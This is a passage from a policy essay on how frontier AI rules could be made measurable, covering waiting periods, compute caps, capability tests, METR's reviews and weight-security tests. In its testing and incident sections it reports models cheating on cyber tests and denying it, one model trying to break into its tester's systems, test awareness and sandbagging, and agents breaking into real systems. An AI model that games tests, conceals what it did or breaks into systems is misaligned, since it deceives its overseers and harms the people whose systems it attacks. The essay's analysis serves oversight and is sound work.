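Senior officials could order a company to stop developing, using or releasing a model to address dangers not foreseen in the standards. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did so, the order would stay in force for a limited time while the court decided. The company would therefore have to comply before the court ruled, a point the reports on the Senate draft left open. The government would have to produce "substantial evidence" of present or imminent severe harm. EPA's asbestos ban failed under a standard with the same name, so the power may be harder to use than it looks.

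ARI hopes that officials would rarely need it, because every framework would have to include conditions for stopping. If the developer and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would halt until they resolved the dispute. It would lose money until it made its case, as a North Sea operator would.

### Slowing down, and the embedded evaluators

Three months after asking for aviation-style testing, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that testing was no longer enough and that companies must slow the improvement of their models. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors. The Hugging Face break-in also alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned group of AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network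 of hijacked computers.

Amodei thought calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from models that weak. By 2026, he thought models were worth studying, and that even an extra year or two of alignment research, which aims to make models behave as intended, could greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed that companies give outside evaluators access, that democratic governments and companies coordinate on safety standards and the rate of progress, and that the United States seek an understanding with authoritarian governments. He also asked for legal protection for agreements among competitors to slow down, because these may violate antitrust law, as Parekh (2026) notes in the newsletter *AI*.

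Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. They would have continuing access much like an employee's, check whether the company kept its safety commitments, and report incidents. Amodei cited the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Wills proposes similar supervision for AI, but by government supervisors who could delay a release.

### Self-interest and regulatory capture

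That difference is central to the criticism in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Karpf argues that bank supervisors have influence because the government requires them and can impose severe fines, whereas evaluators invited by a company have no such backing. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator who sits beside its engineers for a fifth of their pay will eventually apply to join them. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's audits of the energy company Enron before it collapsed.

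Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to commercial ambition. Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation. Karpf also thinks Amodei favours only regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as requiring every company to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already has. The industry would then shape its own regulator, a problem known as regulatory capture.

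Some of this overlooks what Anthropic had already proposed. Its June framework would exclude evaluators with a financial interest in the developer, and it suggests paying evaluators from a common fund and making them wait before taking a job in the industry. It would also give a government agency the power to act on their findings. In his September essay, Amodei called on governments to require embedded evaluators. In November he warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

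I find Karpf's argument about enforcement more convincing than his argument about motives. A rule can benefit the company that proposes it and still be good, and legislators can judge it on its contents. But until a law passes, Anthropic can end the evaluators' access at any time, however good its intentions.

The charge of self-interest gained some support in October, when a draft bill leaked that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft contained nothing on pacing. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said such ideas were so new that Anthropic was still working on "if or how" to turn them into policy language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). A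 month later, Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, still thought nobody knew what pacing meant or how to implement it.

### Five principles for a law

An early proposal, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), outlined five principles for legislation and described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily.

| Principle | What the law would require | Is it a specific limit yet? | What Anthropic has adopted |
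|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training or internally using a new frontier model | The timing is specific, but the content is not | Publishes risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by an agency or licensed outsiders; government power to block release, training or internal use | No; the test is "unacceptable risk" | Assessment by METR, a nonprofit evaluator; a pause in general releases of new frontier models |
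| Embedded evaluators | "Roughly employee-like access" for outsiders | Partly; access is easy to check, but its adequacy is not | Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture |
| Speed limit on RSI | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve later ones | Nearly | A wait of 14 days |
| Pacing the frontier | No training or release beyond certain capabilities without matching safeguards | No; nobody has set the levels | A training delay of at least six weeks; limited internal use of one model |

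The first two principles go beyond the June framework, which focused on blocking models that a company had deployed or was about to deploy. Under them, the government could also stop a training run. Parekh describes the second and fifth principles together as close to a licence to train, and as the most far-reaching idea in the essay. They would also settle whether a safety duty in American law covers a model that the company never sells, a question that troubles the European Commission.

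Amodei would keep the ordinary duty of care alongside these rules. A company that failed to take reasonable care would still be liable for the resulting harm, even if it had obeyed the new law, according to passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he also wanted a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas.

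The voluntary steps involve some sacrifice. Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the company has stopped general releases of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) names the three organisations whose evaluators now work inside the company.

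The delays do not seem to have frightened investors, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the announcement came amid mounting criticism from the AI safety community, once the company's closest ally. According to Parekh, Amodei calls the steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic could abandon any of them without breaking a promise.

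### The waiting period

The speed limit comes closest to a rule that an inspector could enforce. Its threshold is 60 to 90 days, and an inspector could check it simply by comparing the date when training ended with the date when the model first worked on its successors. Embedded evaluators could find the second date in internal access logs.

The difficulty lies in deciding when the clock starts and what the model may not do while it runs. The wait would apply to a model with "significantly greater capabilities". A company that improved its model by 3 percent every two weeks might argue that no single version was significantly better, although after a year the model would be more than twice as capable on the same scale:

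1.03^26 ≈ 2.16.

A regulator could prevent this by comparing each version with the last one that went through a full waiting period. The regulator would still need an agreed scale for measuring capability.

The restricted activity is also hard to define. Anthropic's 14-day rule covers research aimed at improving future models but lets employees use the new model for safety and security work. An engineer might ask the model to repair software that both the safety team and the training team use. Amodei describes RSI as a spectrum, from routine tasks such as writing code to filter data to AI that builds its successor without human involvement.

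Regulators could at least collect evidence on how far along this spectrum the companies are. ARI would require confidential quarterly reports on the automation of AI research, with material changes reported within four business days. METR published an estimate in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The estimate suggests that a method may be possible, though it comes from one evaluator and is not the accepted method that Khan found missing.

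How much time would a waiting period buy? Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway RSI from the point where humans lose control. If all progress stops during each wait, Anthropic's version gains

6 × 14 = 84 days.

On the same assumptions, a wait of 60 to 90 days would gain 360 to 540 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses a forecasting model and gets much lower figures. If the longer wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and the arrival of AI that can do nearly all office work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about 2 and 4 weeks, respectively. The estimates measure different milestones, and Lifland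 stresses how uncertain his are. But a wait probably delays progress by less than its full length, because researchers keep working with the older models during it.

In Lifland's model, the six-week pretraining delay, which received much of the attention, would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. He thinks the model somewhat underestimates the effect. The delay may still be worthwhile for its stated purpose of giving Anthropic time to protect the AI model's weights and improve its alignment.

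Häggström calls the 14-day wait wholly inadequate and objects that Anthropic will not adopt a 60-day wait alone. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should delay that outcome whatever its rivals do. Amodei defends the decision by arguing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also thinks even a short wait keeps a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, and says Anthropic may lengthen it. If he is right that a company would lose too much ground by waiting 60 days while its rivals don't, that is a good argument for putting the wait into law.

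### Blocking models that outrun their safeguards

For the fifth principle, Amodei considered having a government either cap the computing power that companies use for AI research or block the training and deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. He is open to both but prefers the second, because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. He suggested that Congress empower a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to decide when a pause is needed.

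This is roughly a North Sea safety case applied to training, in which the company stops unless its safeguards are good enough. The agency would have to measure how dangerous the model is and how well the company can control it, then decide whether that control is sufficient for the danger. A company could dispute either measurement or the decision.

Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, prefers caps on computation for this reason. He thinks disputes over blocking are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. He still supports giving the government the power to block, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. His larger disagreement with Amodei is over pausing AI research. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown, while Amodei considers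 a full pause neither feasible nor desirable.

OpenAI's leaders published their own essay on pacing a few hours after Amodei's. They want shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, which companies would raise only as safeguards were shown to work. According to Parekh, they name no waiting period, government role or means of enforcement. OpenAI said in its June blueprint that no single company should decide the pace of AI, so its leaders agree with Karpf on that point. But shared limits without enforcement still leave the decision to the companies.

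### What would move each plan to its next step

| Plan | Next step | What would bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June framework | New criteria for which developers it covers | An agency's review, at least once a year |
| Anthropic's June framework | A stronger power to block | A new decision by legislators |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Accepted tests for severe risks | CAISI develops them with the companies |
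| ARI's blueprint | Stricter minimum standards | A review on a fixed cycle |
| ARI's blueprint | Private firms share the examinations | An official certifies that enough qualified firms exist |
| Amodei's November principles | A waiting period longer than 90 days | An agency's decision |
| Anthropic's voluntary wait | More than 14 days | The company's decision |

ARI's proposal has the most dependable mechanism because its standards come up for review whether or not anyone thinks the science is ready. If the regulator does nothing, the existing minimum stays in force. OpenAI's plan gives CAISI a task, but companies could release new models before CAISI finishes it.

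ARI's blueprint also has an expiry date, with the whole law lapsing after nine years unless Congress renews it. Developers that dislike the standards would therefore have a reason to block renewal. Letting only the compute threshold lapse would reduce that danger.

Events have a smaller role. Under ARI's plan, an incident report or a whistleblower can lead to a special examination of one company. Anthropic adopted its 14-day wait a few weeks after announcing that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, but no law required it to respond.

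The largest step in Anthropic's sequence, from treating AI like aircraft to treating it like nuclear material, has no date, trigger or responsible agency. It would need another Act of Congress, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. Amodei complained in June that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI may change beyond recognition in that time. Of his proposals, only the waiting period clearly allows for this, because an agency could lengthen it substantially without a new law.

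## Which limits on AI can be measured and checked

Amodei's waiting period needs a scale for comparing models, OpenAI's plan needs tests that nobody has devised, and ARI's minimum standards still need specific levels. Lawmakers who want a limit that an inspector could enforce have four main candidates, each incomplete in a different way.

| | Training computation | Dangerous capability | Security of model weights | Incident reporting |
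|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thing measured | Operations used to train a model | What a model can do, such as help build a weapon | Whether an attacker can copy the weights | Time between learning of an incident and reporting it |
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP in the EU, 10^26 in California | Each developer sets its own | "Adequate" in the EU; the developer's own promise in California | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York |
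| Method | Arithmetic, checked against chip records | No agreed test | Staged attacks, long familiar in data security | Comparing two dates |
| Who checks | Regulator, from company records | Mostly the developer, with some outside evaluators | Professional testers could | State agency |
| Consequence | More duties | Extra safeguards, or no release | A fine, if a regulator can show a breach | A fine |

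### Training computation

Two facts about a model are enough to estimate the computation that went into training it:

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

N is the number of parameters, or individual weights, in the model, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in its training text. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about four more. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, N counts only that fraction.

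A model with 400 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is well over the EU's threshold of 10^25 but well under California's 10^26. The developer would have to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold.

An inspector can check a developer's reported training compute against the hardware it used. Suppose a developer reports 3.6 × 10^25 operations, using 16,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second and ran at 40 percent of full speed. The run should have taken about 65 days. If the cloud company billed for 200 days, the true total is probably closer to 1.1 × 10^26, which would exceed the 10^26 threshold in California's law.

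Developers can count training computation fairly reliably, but the count becomes a worse indicator of danger over time. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP in 2026 would take 5 × 10^25 in 2027 and about 1.3 × 10^25 in 2029. California's threshold of 10^26 would not cover the 2027 model, even though it would be as capable as the 2026 one. Legislators could keep lowering the threshold, but chips also get cheaper, so a lower threshold would cover more and more developers whose models are far behind the best. The chairs of the EU's code already had this concern about a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

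Developers also do a lot of work after the main training run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to success. If the model in the example writes 25 trillion tokens of attempts and then trains on all of them, the total has three components:

- 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for the main run;
- 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP for training on the attempts;
- 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP for writing them, at two operations per parameter per token.

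The total is 9.6 × 10^25 operations if the computation used to write the attempts is excluded, just under the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53, and 1.16 × 10^26 if it is included. SB 53 counts later training, but a developer could try to argue that writing the attempts is not training.

The total also leaves out the computation done when a model is used, as Ball and Ramakrishnan objected. The same model needs 8 × 10^11 operations to write one token, so a 500-token answer takes 4 × 10^14 operations. If it reasons for 5 million tokens before answering, it uses 10,000 times as much computation.

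### Caps and licences

California and the EU use computation only to decide which developers owe further duties. Some campaigners want to cap it. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes banning any model that takes more than 10^27 FLOP and any AI system that runs at more than 10^20 FLOP per second. Governments could adjust both limits. Developers would have to report models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second. They would start with good-faith estimates every quarter and eventually attach a cryptographic record to everything a model produces.

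Aguirre would enforce the caps partly through the chips. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and they could build in hardware that confirms a chip's location, blocks connections to chips that are not on an approved list, or shuts the chip down unless a regulator renews permission for it to run. Such a limit could take effect without a court first deciding what "reasonable" means.

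The speed cap is very high. Suppose 700 agents, about as many as took part in the Hugging Face break-in, run on the 400-billion-parameter model and each write 100 tokens a second. Together they use

700 × 100 × 8 × 10^11 = 5.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second,

which is less than a thousandth of the cap and also below the reporting threshold. This is not quite a refutation, since Aguirre wants the caps to prevent runaway superintelligence and proposes licences, safety cases and strict liability for lesser dangers. But it shows how much harm is possible far below the ceiling.

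Aguirre acknowledges that computation is a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. He also acknowledges that faster chips would bring ever smaller clusters under the rules, and that better algorithms might call for a lower cap or make computation largely irrelevant. He expects objections about privacy and surveillance. He adds that the plan needs at least the United States and China to decide against building superintelligence, because a developer can get around one country's ban by moving abroad.

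The same two figures define the top tier in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025). Nobody could train or release a system above them until an international agreement lifted the cap. Below the top tier, a system's tier depends on how many of three qualities it has to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence.

| Strong qualities | Before training | Before release |
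|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
| One | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities |
| Two | Registration | Authorities approve an assessment that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level |
| Three | Authorities approve a safety and security plan | Authorities certify a mathematical proof that the system meets its specification, including a kill switch that nobody can remove |

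Only the cap is a specific limit. A system has "strong autonomy" if it can carry out long tasks "without significant human oversight", and a company could argue for months about what counts as "significant". The agents that attacked Hugging Face arguably had all three qualities, and nobody can yet prove mathematically that a model of that kind is controllable. The scheme might therefore ban today's leading models even if none of them reaches 10^27 FLOP.

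*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes licences instead of a cap. A developer would need one licence to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and another to build applications on a licensed model, although the regulator would automatically approve applications that add no significant capability. Data centres that exceed 10^17 FLOP per second would also need a licence, which would require them to track their hardware and know their customers. A hundred chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second, would reach that threshold, so it would cover many data centres that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

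The regulator that ControlAI proposes would also enforce four bans. Developers could not build AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, AI that lacks a safety case, AI that can escape its designated environment, or AI that improves other AI. If a company broke a ban, the regulator could withdraw its licences, delete its systems and pursue criminal charges. An AI Safety Board would set the thresholds and could order a shutdown.

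These are severe consequences for bans that set a threshold of zero but often have no method of measurement. One example is the ban on AI that improves AI. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's list, which includes the fact that Claude now "leads" 26 percent of AI development tasks at Anthropic. Amodei replied that this was ordinary business. ControlAI presumably wants to outlaw it, but an inspector would still have to decide whether the ban covers Claude fixing a bug in a program that loads training data.

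The advantage of licensing is that a developer must wait until the regulator is satisfied, as a North Sea operator must. Nobody has to judge a safety case to apply a cap, but that also means safeguards don't count. A cap would ban a well-controlled model at 2 × 10^27 FLOP and allow a poorly controlled one at 9 × 10^26. Caps therefore seem more useful as a backstop against very large jumps in compute than as the main safety rule.

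### Tests of dangerous capability

A limit on what a model can do, like the tiers in the EU's code, would be much more closely tied to the danger. If a model completes a dangerous task without cheating, it has the ability. A failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because it might have succeeded with better tools or prompts.

Chance also limits what a low score can prove. If a model fails all 100 attempts at a dangerous task, the test shows with 95 percent confidence only that its true success rate is below about 3 percent. At a 3 percent rate, 1,000 people who each tried once would succeed about 30 times.

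Even that calculation assumes the model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests frontier models, examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. According to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in 96 percent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

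Suppose a model behaves well in all 500 test scenarios but suspects a test in 480 of them. If the suspicion makes no difference, its true rate of misbehaviour is probably below 0.6 percent. If the model always behaves well when it suspects a test, only the other 20 scenarios count, and they show that the rate is below about 14 percent. Testers can't tell which figure to believe, because the suspicion alone doesn't show whether the model behaved differently. A model may also suspect a test without writing it down. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that models are aware of being tested more often than the company thinks.

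The 96 percent figure concerns tests of behaviour. In tests of ability, the corresponding worry is that a model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that, by December 2025, the institute had found that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted, but had found no evidence that they did so spontaneously. That was reassuring at the time, but the finding is now a year old.

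Cheating can make a model's test scores too high. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the AI Security Institute gave five frontier models cybersecurity tasks, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. The institute treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some cases. In one task that was impossible because of a configuration error, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems.

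A regulator would have trouble scoring that run, because the model failed the task but tried to break into the examiner's computers. Such an attempt is better evidence of how dangerous a model is than its results on most of the tasks.

The tester can also have to suspend its work. The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after AI agents acted against real people during one of them. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume. If a law had required those tests before release, either every developer would have had to wait or the government would have had to allow the release of untested models. A statute that depends on one laboratory needs to specify which of these would happen if testing stopped.

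### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The best evidence on how a legal threshold might work comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic's August report. In that report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to a blogger's reading, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring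 was weaker than outsiders could tell.

Anthropic would have passed under a law that allowed a release whenever an independent assessor agreed that the risk was "low". But the assessors' reason was the model's limited ability, which would no longer apply once the company trained a much more capable model. A better law would require separate findings on how dangerous the model could be and on whether the safeguards would hold if it were that dangerous. One model's limited ability could then justify its release without also justifying the release of its successor.

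The review was also "relatively lightweight", in its reviewers' words, and relied only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing.

METR then studied in much more depth how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by 15 July.

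The disagreement was over a very small difference. Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it called it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the wider assessment put the overall acceleration at about 2, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3.

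Suppose a law required extra safeguards once AI doubled the speed of a company's research. An estimated speedup of 1.97 times, with a range of 1.3 to 3, would not show whether the company had crossed that threshold, so the law would have to specify what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. A regulator required to prove that the figure was above 2 would lose, and so would a developer required to prove that it was below 2. The burden of proof therefore matters far more than whether Congress sets the threshold at 1.9 or 2.1.

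A law would also have to set a fixed threshold, because Anthropic changed its own thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons from one risk report to the next.

The public can't judge the dispute for itself. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Trade secrecy is a fair reason to withhold evidence from competitors, but would be a poor one for withholding it from a regulator or a judge.

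Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of verifying companies' claims, because the claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, agrees with Khan that there is no settled way to measure the risk of losing control. She wants outside investigators to produce evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that scientists can check the reasoning and companies can work towards shared standards. If she is right, a numerical legal threshold for loss of control would be a guess for now, but the law could still impose a duty to produce and keep the evidence.

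Others share Karpf's doubt that evaluators invited by a company can act as a check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points to METR's small staff and its social ties with employees of AI companies. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR has nevertheless published unwelcome findings, which is some evidence of independent judgement. In May, for example, it published a finding that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

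### Incident reports

A reporting deadline avoids most of these problems. Its weak point is the date on which the clock starts.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of its cybersecurity tests and announced in July that Claude models had broken into real systems on three occasions. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth break-in, which had happened in January. A legal deadline of 72 hours from discovery would have allowed Anthropic to report that incident seven months after it happened.

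Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no other case as serious. Such a search is evidently possible, so a law could require developers, for example, to keep the records of every cybersecurity test for two years and search them within 14 days.

A regulator could measure how good the search is, for example by planting 100 fake incidents among the records and requiring the developer to find at least 95. The AI Security Institute did something similar when it checked its monitor for detecting cheating against examples that people had identified by hand.

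### Turning "reasonable care" into a security rule

Rules on the theft of model weights are easier to write than rules on capability because they apply to a company's computers and staff, not to the hidden abilities of a model. The FTC already requires penetration tests of some financial companies. A law might begin with a general duty: "A developer must take reasonable care against theft of its model weights." A regulator could convert it as follows, although the exact figures are only illustrations:

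1. **Measure.** The share of a decoy file that attackers can copy out of the developer's systems. The decoy holds random data, is as large as the real weights, and has the same protections.
2. **Threshold.** Less than 1 percent of the file in 30 days.
3. **Test.** A professional team starts with the laptop and account of an ordinary engineer. It attacks before a training run passes 10^26 FLOP and once every six months afterwards, without telling the developer the dates.
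4. **Checker.** The regulator chooses the team, sends the developer the bill, and receives the full report.
5. **Penalty.** A developer that refuses or obstructs a test pays $1 million a day. One that fails has 30 days to pass a second test, and must otherwise disconnect the weights from every network until it does.

The threshold is based on how long it would take to steal the whole model. If each parameter takes two bytes, the weights of a 400-billion-parameter model fill 800 gigabytes, and 1 percent is 8 gigabytes. A thief who could take only 8 gigabytes every 30 days would need 3,000 days, or about eight years, to get all the weights. If the team can copy half the file in 30 days, a real thief would need only two months.

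A court could easily establish whether the team had copied 8 gigabytes. Passing the test would not prove that the weights are safe from a foreign intelligence service, but the rule at least specifies which attacker they are safe from.

### Meeting the letter and missing the purpose

A developer could pass this test even if its real weights were easy to steal. It might put the decoy on its most secure servers while its researchers keep a second copy of the real weights on a less secure cluster. The attackers start with an ordinary engineer's access, so the test doesn't measure the risk from an administrator who takes a bribe. It also provides little evidence about the risk from a model that tries to copy itself.

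The number can also go out of date. Engineers can often store a model's parameters in half a byte each with only a modest loss of quality. This shrinks the 800 gigabytes to 200, so a thief who compresses the file before sending it needs about two years instead of eight. Someone who can ask the model millions of questions might not need the file at all, because they could train a copy on its answers.

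The regulator could amend the rule to cover every copy and every administrator. But it would usually learn of each gap only after somebody had used it, and amendments can take a long time, as OSHA's exposure limits show.

So the law should keep the original sentence about reasonable care alongside the test. If thieves took the second copy, the developer could not defend itself by saying it had passed the test, because it knew the copy existed and protecting or deleting it would have cost very little compared with the loss. The testers' reports would also help a court determine what the developer had known about its weaknesses and when.

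The statute would also need to state that the test does not displace the general duty. Otherwise, the regulator could face the same limit as OSHA, which normally cannot use its general duty clause to demand more than an existing standard does. The statute should require any order under the duty to name the remedy, such as deleting the second copy by Friday, because a court vacated the LabMD order for not specifying what the company had to do.
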